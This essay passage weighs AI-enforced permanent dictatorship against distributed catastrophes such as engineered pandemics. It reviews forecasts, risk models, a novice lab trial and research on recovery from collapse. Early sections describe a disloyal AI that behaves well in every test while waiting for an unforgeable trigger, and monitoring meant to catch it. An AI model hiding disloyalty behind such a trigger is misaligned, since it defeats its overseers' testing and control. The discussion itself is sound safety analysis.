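The stored goal also needs someone to carry it out. Human officials have their own aims and sometimes stage coups to pursue them. AI officials would be more reliable only if people had solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think lock-in requires only a fairly easy version, because human-level systems would be enough and a regime without competitors could use slow, expensive methods to check them. The systems' values also would not have to match the founders' exactly, since one slightly faulty handover to an AI might preserve more of those values than a faulty handover to every new human generation.

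An AI system that starts out loyal might still drift, because it has to keep learning and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. To prevent this, the institution could reset systems to an earlier state, have less-exposed copies supervise those that had learned more, or let many copies vote. It could also steer its systems away from arguments that tended to shift their values. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

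Testing an AI system's loyalty would be hard because a disloyal system could behave well in every simulated crisis and wait for a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but infeasible to find. The proposed solutions are to supervise the system whenever such an input appears and to read its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and his co-authors think a high degree of transparency is more likely than not achievable for an institution willing to spend heavily on it, but that falls far short of guaranteeing loyalty for a million years.

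AI officials would not age, which would remove the problem of succession, but it is unclear how much longer this would keep a regime in power. Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change communist ideology. However, *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power for other reasons first. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would remove ordinary disloyalty, but each copy might want to be the one in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* raises a milder form of this worry, that emulated humans might each pursue their own happiness, and argues that purpose-built AI would probably serve better.

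### Rebels and rivals

If AI systems did all the essential work, the population could not bring down a government by striking or deserting. People would have to attack it, and an AI system could watch each of them. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more rented for about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people constantly at that price would have cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and even the slowest of those rates would bring the annual cost below $20 trillion in twenty years.

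Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

Outside rivals are different because the argument excludes them by assumption. It starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and the question is whether anyone could take that dominance away. Clare's 5% chance of success, by contrast, includes the difficulty of gaining it.

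| Step | Needs solved alignment? | Needs world control? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and copying the goal | Not for a text or a brain emulation | Only against deliberate destruction of every copy |
| Judging new cases | Yes, if the judge is an AGI | No |
| Loyal AI police, soldiers and officials | Yes | No, but control makes alignment easier |
| Preventing drift | Yes, with continual testing | Only if the method is to halt progress everywhere |
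| Ending the threat from other states | Yes, for the AI forces involved | Yes, or defences that nobody can overcome |

Rivals threaten a regime's internal stability as well as its borders. If its neighbours are running fast AI, a regime can't run slow, heavily supervised AI without falling behind, so it needs a better solution to alignment than a world government does.

### How long it could last

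Finnveden and his co-authors call the arguments about storage and about preventing disruption "solid". They are less sure that AI systems would keep carrying out the goal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long while completely stagnant. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they would give this a probability of at least 20%.

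Natural threats would not end an AI-backed regime early. "AGI and Lock-in" cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. An AI civilisation should be safer than that, because it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked the sun. Complex life on Earth probably has another one to two billion years before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. To outlast this, a regime would have to settle other star systems, which would be difficult if it had secured its rule by halting technological progress too early. Meeting a stronger alien civilisation could also end its rule, though probably not for billions of years.

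These limits are so distant that they hardly affect a comparison with pandemics. In the invented example, d is 1 in 10,000, so a regime lasts at most 10,000 years on average, and it makes little difference whether it could otherwise have survived for a million years or a trillion.

### What could still end it

A founder who specifies the goal badly gets a regime he did not want, but it may last just as long as the one he intended. *AGI and Lock-in* says that even an incoherent set of values could persist if the institution prevented anyone from thinking it through. Bad specification shortens a regime's life only if it leads the AI systems to undermine the regime. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that failing to solve alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in charge, which would end the dictatorship but do little to help the people living under it.

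A better reason to doubt permanence is that the ruler might change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might cede power or reflect at length on his values, although he thinks reflection is less likely when nobody can argue back. A ruler with nothing left to fear might also govern better. Even a very small chance that he changes his mind matters over such long periods. An immortal ruler with a 0.1% chance each year of giving up power would rule for a thousand years on average. For the average to be a million years, the yearly chance would have to be one in a million. So a regime that lasts that long probably needs a ruler who has deliberately made himself, or his successors, unable to reconsider.

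Finnveden and his co-authors concede that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they could not later change. MacAskill replies that future technology may let people fix their own beliefs, and that zealots might do so to prove their loyalty. A reader of his forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* objected that self-modification and the design of new beings would make society less stable. The objection is reasonable, because tools that change minds can spread new values as easily as they can protect old ones. They make permanence more likely only if one authority controls them and wants everything to stay as it is.

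Past dictators had a practical reason to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators, who control policy and appointments without much constraint from a party or army, faced exile, prison or death after losing power. Future rulers will know this, but the AI that could enforce a dictatorship could also enforce an amnesty, which might make stepping down safer than it has ever been.

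Rival states might not end a regime either. MacAskill argues that a country could lock in its own government and keep its share of world power if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, have been temporary so far, but he thinks they could last once there are no major technologies left to invent. Two countries could also agree to a treaty and have AI systems that both had verified enforce it indefinitely. Lock-in therefore doesn't strictly require world government, but without one it depends on a military balance that nobody can predict, so the case for it is weaker than the case for lock-in under a single dominant power.

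### MacAskill's path-dependence

In the 2025 essay, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how valuable the future is. The term covers more than dictatorship. If the United States led the way to AGI and built liberal values into its institutions, he says, the people who wrote its constitution might have had this kind of influence.

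He expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he is guessing how much of the future's value will be settled by 2100. A good outcome that became secure would also shrink the variance, so the one-third figure is not a probability of tyranny.

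MacAskill also gives a reason the two kinds of failure may be connected. Rapid technological progress could spread dangerous tools, including bioweapons, and governments would have good reason to respond with widespread surveillance, which would also help them stay in power. Even surveillance adopted only to prevent distributed misuse could therefore lower a regime's exit rate and help the regime reach lock-in escape velocity.

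But the early years could be less stable than history suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that AGI might speed up wars and shifts of power along with everything else. If politics ran ten times faster, a regime with the monarchies' 2% annual exit rate would face about an 18% risk of falling each calendar year. Rulers would have a strong motive to invest in stability, but many might fall before the investment paid off.

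### Would the world get there eventually?

There is a simple argument that even an unlikely lock-in will happen if we wait long enough. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. If permanent dictatorship is an absorbing state, and the world has a constant 1% chance of entering it each century, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years is about 63%, and within 100,000 years it is over 99.99%. Finnveden and his co-authors use the general form of this argument, without these numbers, as a reason to expect society to eventually stabilise some of its features.

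The result depends on the entry risk persisting. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the total chance of ever entering is only about 2%. If it falls by a tenth each century, the total is about 9.5%. A risk that came from a short window of AI advantage would fall like this. A partial reply is that a risk that stays low forever needs something to keep it low. "AGI and Lock-in" notes that if the world ever made these stable states permanently very unlikely, some stabilisation would already have happened. But that could be a modest and welcome kind, such as a durable rule against anyone seizing control.

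It also depends on exit being impossible. Keep the entry risk at 1% per century and suppose that a fallen dictatorship returns the world to its earlier, open condition:

| Chance of exit per century | Chance of being under the regime after 10,000 years | Long-run chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 87% (2% a year, as for monarchies) | 1% | 1% |

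The long-run probability of being under such a regime is the entry rate divided by the sum of the entry and exit rates. If there is any chance of exit, that probability is below 100% and depends on how often people escape such regimes compared with how often they fall into them. Over 10,000 years, an exit chance of 0.1% per century barely lowers the risk, whereas 10% removes most of it and the historical exit rate removes almost all of it.

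Even if a permanent dictatorship would have no exit, the world could settle into another permanent state first. If each century brings a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship and a 4% chance of a constitution that permanently prevents one, the dictatorship comes first only about a fifth of the time. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers is also permanent, and a constant 1% risk of that per century likewise adds up to a 63% chance over 10,000 years. The argument is a reason to take small, repeated risks of permanent loss seriously, whether they come from a dictator or a pathogen, but it doesn't show which we should fear more.

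## Forecasts of engineered pandemics and AI-assisted attacks

The most detailed probabilities for distributed failure are forecasts of epidemics that people cause. These range from outbreaks that kill 100,000 people, far fewer than COVID-19 did, to outbreaks that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive in the world. Most of the forecasts also count epidemics that governments start, and some count laboratory accidents, so they overstate the danger from small groups and individuals. But they all leave out other forms of distributed misuse, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month.

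### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on various threats. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could revise them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

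The organisers kept the most serious biological questions out of the team discussions because they feared participants would write down dangerous ideas. They asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the medians from the closing survey and the tournament's forecasts for a smaller event, the death of more than 1% of humanity.

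| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' extinction figure is one-eightieth of their catastrophe figure, whereas the experts' is one-third. The groups are much closer on the earlier stages. The superforecasters' medians imply that 20% of the engineered pandemics that kill 1% of humanity go on to kill 10%, and the experts' medians imply 29%. Most of the hundredfold gap over extinction therefore comes from the last step, in which a disease that has killed a tenth of humanity kills almost everyone else. (These are ratios between group medians, which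 can differ from the ratio a typical participant had in mind.)

The experts' one-third figure is based on very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, answered the opening survey, and only seven answered the closing one. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so one or two different volunteers could have changed it a lot. The institute had also recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk. When a reader of Williams's post asked about this, the reply was that these experts were probably more worried than attendees at an ordinary global health security conference.

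The superforecasters' ratio of one-eightieth comes from a larger sample, 73 people, but it isn't much more reliable. Their median forecast for extinction fell about tenfold between the opening and closing surveys, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude, so the earlier ratio would have been several times higher. They also earned their good record on questions that resolve within a couple of years.

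People also have trouble with very small probabilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. An institute employee expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a much weaker effect would matter for an estimate as low as 0.01%.

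Earlier estimates don't settle the disagreement. Williams compares the tournament's results with Toby Ord's 3.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2120, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 figure of about 2% for extinction by 2100, and Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 figure of 0.01%. These estimates cover slightly different events, but the differences are too small to explain a range of more than 300 to 1. Both groups in the tournament thought biological risks less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

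Participants also forecast the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030 and by 2050. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts their answers into yearly rates. The experts' risk is 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050, and 0.05% afterwards, so more than three-quarters of their risk for the century falls before 2050. The superforecasters' rate stays between 0.04% and 0.06%. If the experts are right about how the risk changes over time, extending the rate for the 2030s over a whole century would greatly exaggerate the total. But people who answer the same question for several dates may not raise their answers enough for the most distant one.

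Scattered actors account for only part of this danger. When the organisers asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state actors. On those figures, distributed failures make up about a fifth of the expected attacks. The experts' median was zero for both, which shows only that at least half of them answered zero to each question. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the 8% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by the same date. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected the questions, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. Laboratory accidents could also explain some of the gap.

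Many participants doubted that anyone would find such weapons useful, because nobody can control whom a contagious disease infects. This argument applies better to governments, which have other weapons and populations to protect, than to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. The participants expected technology to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen. The institute's next study examined whether AI would do this.

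### The 2025 forecast of AI and epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The participants then estimated it again, assuming that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

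The median expert initially forecast 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Several other hypothetical abilities raised the forecast by about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They are a far better sample than the tournament's seven, although the event they were forecasting is much less severe.

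The experts also thought safeguards would help a great deal. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI developers also kept their models closed and stopped users from bypassing safety measures, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove almost nine-tenths of the increase above the 0.3% baseline.

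The 0.4% figure is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much each one reduces the risk. The difference matters to anyone worried about concentrated power, because screening DNA orders doesn't change who controls AI, whereas keeping models closed lets their owners decide who may use them. If screening alone achieved most of the reduction, governments could substantially reduce the distributed danger without making the concentrated one worse.

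Oddly, the experts' median forecast was higher for AI that scored well on a test (1.5%) than for AI that actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%). Perhaps they thought a model that could outperform virologists would help trained biologists as well as beginners. Or the medians may be too imprecise for a difference of a quarter of a percentage point to mean anything.

Participants mostly expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. The researchers think AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

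The 1.5% forecast can't be read as the current yearly risk, because a forecaster who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s, when asked to suppose it passed by early 2026, probably pictured AI advancing unexpectedly fast in every respect. The result is less alarming if AI passed because the test was easier than it looked, or because answering questions is a small part of laboratory work. The participants' mistake is still concerning, since people who underestimate AI's progress this badly may underestimate the danger too. Deciding how much weight to give a test score requires some account of how the ability it measures would lead to more epidemics, and some evidence from an actual laboratory.

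### Righetti's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides such an account. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, also worked on the 2025 forecast. His model covers only epidemics started by attacks from individuals or very small groups, so it is closer to distributed misuse than either of the forecasts. It multiplies together the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them with the ability, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths.

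Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. His estimate rises to 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0%, if AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory and helps them produce plans that a panel of security specialists considers satisfactory. His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to about 13% for the AI scenario. Neither estimate accounts for new safeguards.

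GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an undated web abstract of the same report, gives lower figures, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The full report was double-blind peer reviewed and cites a preprint from September 2025, so its higher figures are probably the current ones. Which set is used makes little practical difference because the ranges are so wide. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and also arrived at medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their answers are only a limited check on his.

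In the AI scenario, the number of people able to make a known virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because Righetti thinks people with less training are much less likely to try. Multiplying out his central figures suggests that people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about three-quarters of today's risk, but that with AI's help about four-fifths would come from everyone else. This shift worries people about wide access because 150,000 specialists are much easier to monitor than 220 million others.

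Righetti also assumes that people without those doctorates would be twice as willing to try an attack once AI had improved their chances. Without this assumption, the same rough multiplication gives a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. So a little under half of the increase depends on how ability affects motive, and there is very little evidence about that. Righetti lists the rate at which people become willing to attack among the weakest parts of the model.

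He reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 in the AI scenario, but these are the medians of his simulations. An expected-loss calculation requires the average, which a few very bad outcomes pull well above the median. If his uncertainty is roughly log-normal (the logarithms of the possible values form a bell curve), a range as wide as his puts the average at about four times the median, or roughly 9,000 deaths a year for the baseline.

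The largest epidemics have the same effect in the historical record. Righetti finds that most estimates of the average severity of past epidemics lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowers this range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Participants in the 2025 study thought human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people would be much rarer than the record of natural ones would suggest, perhaps because they considered such a deadly virus very hard to design.

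In the model, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. He puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 20 million, so his typical case is considerably milder than that pandemic. If AI or other tools could also discover new viruses, he estimates a yearly risk of 1.3% and raises the top of the range to 100 million deaths, which is about one-eighth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The model covers events from which the world as a whole would almost certainly recover, and it has very little bearing on the rare ones from which it might not.

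### A laboratory trial with novices

Righetti's laboratory threshold depends on the result of a randomised trial, and he helped run a very similar one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary internet sources and 77 to use those sources plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

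Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals but no protocols or human guidance. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome measure was success at all three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The comparison is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI models could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

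The results for individual steps look somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, which means growing human cells and keeping them alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because they had not registered it as a main test and turned to it only because so few people finished, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four finishers with five.

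Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The transcripts suggest that the models were good at step-by-step instructions but often wrong on a task that required more exact analysis.

Righetti's scenario requires a gain of ten percentage points, which would have meant about thirteen successes in the AI group instead of four. The comparison isn't exact, because his threshold uses a different virus and allows three months instead of eight weeks, but models from mid-2025 seem to have fallen well short of it. His 1.0% therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of the risk at that time.

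It is less clear how far the result applies to real attackers. A group might have more money and time than the trial's participants, and a trained biologist, but it would also have to avoid the police and acquire equipment and materials that the trial provided. The trial can't show what later AI models would do, and developers have released considerably stronger ones since the summer of 2025. It does show that a model can do as well as expert virologists on a written test and still give beginners little help in finishing the work.

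### How forecasters changed their minds

Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists did worst, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between.

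This slightly favours the superforecasters in the older disagreement about extinction. People who work on a danger may overestimate how easily others could cause it. But the differences between the groups were noisy, and a prediction about an eight-week trial is very different from a prediction about human extinction. Across the two studies, participants underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work.

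Parry and her co-authors also asked participants how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 participants answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the fifteen people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

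The timing of that survey helps show whether the risk is now 1.5%. The researchers began this work in August 2025 at the earliest, several months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the participants had accepted the earlier conditional forecast, their answers should have started near 1.5%. Their median was 0.3% even before they saw the trial's results, although the criteria for the event were slightly easier to meet. The participants were not the same panel, and some may not have known about o3, but this is still good evidence that a high score on the virology test was less significant than people had expected.

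The forecasters would raise their risk estimate if more participants succeeded in the laboratory. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, they put it at 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. As in Righetti's model, a large increase in ability leads to a smaller increase in risk because very few people want to cause an epidemic.

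They did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. AI quickly overtook their colleagues' predictions on the virology test, so these figures could easily be too low. Parry and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

### From yearly risk to permanent loss

At a constant rate, the yearly forecasts give these chances of at least one epidemic in thirty years:

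| Estimate | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | 0.2% | 6% |
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | 0.3% | 9% |
| Williams and colleagues, half of non-experts able, with safeguards | 0.4% | 11% |
| Righetti, AI scenario | 1.05% | 27% |
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches virologists | 1.5% | 36% |

The surveys asked only about 2028, so the thirty-year figures are an extrapolation that no participant endorsed. Better AI could raise the yearly rate, and better vaccines or screening could lower it. The estimates also share many contributors. Righetti worked on the 2025 forecast and the laboratory trial as well as his own model, and the institute chose the superforecasters who reviewed that model from participants in the 2025 forecast. The rough agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate teams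 would be.

Combining these figures with the tournament's ratios would be a bigger mistake. The experts' one-third chance of extinction applies to disasters that have already killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Nearly all epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people would kill far fewer than that. Multiplying 36% by one-third would give a 12% chance of extinction in thirty years, far higher than any forecast in these studies.

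The way round this is to work with p × r, the disaster's probability times its non-recovery share. A broader definition of the disaster raises p and lowers r in the same proportion, so their product stays the same. If extinction were the only way of failing to recover, that product would simply be the chance of extinction, which the tournament put at 0.01% or 1% by 2100. (Survivors who never rebuilt would add to it.)

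The superforecasters' 0.01% is about 0.00013% a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. With a 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, that implies about one such epidemic in 2,300 would end in extinction. The experts' 1% implies about one in 23. In the terms of the earlier sum, these fractions correspond to non-recovery shares of about 0.04% and 4%. They are only a rough guide because they combine answers from different people in different years.

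In the invented example, a 0.4% chance of permanent loss was enough to make the distributed failure count as much as the durable dictatorship. The biorisk experts' extinction figure is more than twice that, while the superforecasters' is one-fortieth of it. Whether the epidemic risk is 0.2% or 1.5% a year greatly affects how many people are likely to die this century, but the permanent part of the calculation depends much more on whether it uses the extinction estimate of the 73 superforecasters or that of the seven experts.

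## Whether distributed catastrophes can be recovered from

Extinction is only one way civilisation could fail to recover. People could survive a catastrophe but never rebuild, or rebuild and suffer another attack, or gradually lose control of their societies to AI systems without any attack. The prospects for recovery differ so much between these cases that it makes little sense to call distributed failures reversible or irreversible as a group.

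### Surviving a collapse

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to human extinction. She defined collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, clean water and government, failing at the same time for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes, assumed each had happened, and judged whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

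| Share killed | Initial survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure, plus severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure, plus a temporary but possibly worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. One sentence about the worst case describes extinction as "fairly likely", but this contradicts the rest of the post, and a commenter pointed out that it looks like a slip.

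She is optimistic partly because the dead would leave behind food stocks, tools, medicines and fuel. These could sustain a reduced population for between a year and a decade, and in that time people could learn to farm, fish or hunt. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Repopulating the planet would take only 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes.

Survivors would also live in scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose there are 80 groups of 10,000 people and their fates are independent. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 5,000. If each group has a 99% chance, the chance that they all die out is 45%.

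The assumption of independence matters more than the exact odds for each group. If a single cause, such as a pathogen that persists everywhere, has a 5% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, or 250 times the 1 in 5,000. Rodriguez accepts that shared causes would raise her numbers, though she finds it hard to see how a disease could reach scattered groups who rarely travel. A pandemic would spare buildings, machines and farmland, so recovery should be easier than after a nuclear war with the same death toll.

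Some readers thought she was too gloomy about the mildest case. One commenter argued that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not stop industry worldwide, because the survivors would need half as much food and could run the better half of the farms and power plants. Another replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, and that replacing them with soldiers did not look feasible. Which of them is right matters much more for how many people would die and how long recovery would take than for whether anyone would survive.

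The post deliberately leaves out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and a recovery that ends in dystopia. It supports a low risk of extinction after a collapse, but the share of collapses without recovery also has to include those outcomes.

### What rebuilding would need

William MacAskill makes the case for recovery in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The video channel A Happier World, summarising his chapter on collapse, considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as numerous as humanity was in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, libraries to read and probably some engineers and chemists among them. The summary concludes that they would probably rebuild, although it could take centuries. At 1% annual growth, the population would take about 460 years to return to eight billion.

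The historical precedents for recovery are encouraging, but the disasters were small relative to the world's population. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the population recovered in about two centuries. Around 140,000 people died after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, yet the city regained its population within a decade. Rome's population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. In each case, most of the world's people survived, and A Happier World notes that no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity.

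MacAskill also relies on damage being uneven. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes him doubting that even severe climate change would lead directly to collapse, because temperate regions and rich countries would cope much better than the tropics. Rodriguez uses the same reasoning about nuclear winter, which would be milder in the Southern Hemisphere. The reasoning is less reassuring for a contagious disease, because travelers can carry it to places that would otherwise have been refuges.

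Energy is a more serious difficulty. Survivors might struggle to make solar panels or wind turbines at first, so they would probably need coal, and the most accessible coal is running out. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* compares the problem to picking apples with a ladder. Each civilisation takes the low fruit, so after each collapse the next one needs a longer ladder to feed the same number of people. Some resources would be easier to get the second time, though, such as metal, which earlier generations had to mine but survivors could take from ruined cities.

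Slow progress would not necessarily mean permanent failure. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, there would be only about a 1% chance that a natural catastrophe would end a recovery that took 10,000 years. The risk would be higher for a small farming population, which would be more vulnerable than today's civilisation.

A catastrophe with a long recovery still does great harm. In the earlier invented example, the catastrophe had a 20% probability and recovery took about 50 years. If recovery took 500 years on average, the score would rise from about 10 to 95, nearly twice that of the durable dictatorship, even with no permanent cases. But 20% is far too high a probability for a catastrophe on that scale, and at 1% the score would be about 5.

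Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, is more concerned about institutions. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he said the chapter concludes that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thought the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. For example, a society could regain its population and industry under an emergency government that never gave up its powers. That would not count as recovery by the earlier standard, which requires people to keep or regain meaningful agency.

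### Repeated attacks

Hiroshima rebuilt in peacetime, and nobody bombed it again. Survivors of an AI-assisted attack might be attacked again while they rebuild, because other groups could still have the same means.

One recovery is weak evidence that people would recover from the next catastrophe. If a tenth of catastrophes were permanent, people would recover from nine in ten, so a single recovery would hardly help distinguish that risk from a much lower one. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are permanent would take about 300 recoveries without a failure. Small risks also accumulate. If 1% of catastrophes are permanent, the chance that at least one of five will be is about 5%. If the share starts at 1% and doubles each time because each rebuilding is harder than the last, the chance is about 28%.

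Another attack could also interrupt rebuilding. Suppose a society needs 50 years without an attack to recover, and each attack sends it back to the start. Recovery would take about 65 years on average with a 1% yearly chance of attack, about 240 years at 5%, and about 1,900 years at 10%. The forecasts of human-caused epidemics run from about 0.2% to 1.5% a year, mostly for outbreaks far too small to need 50 years of recovery. Interruption would therefore matter only if attacks became much more common or much worse.

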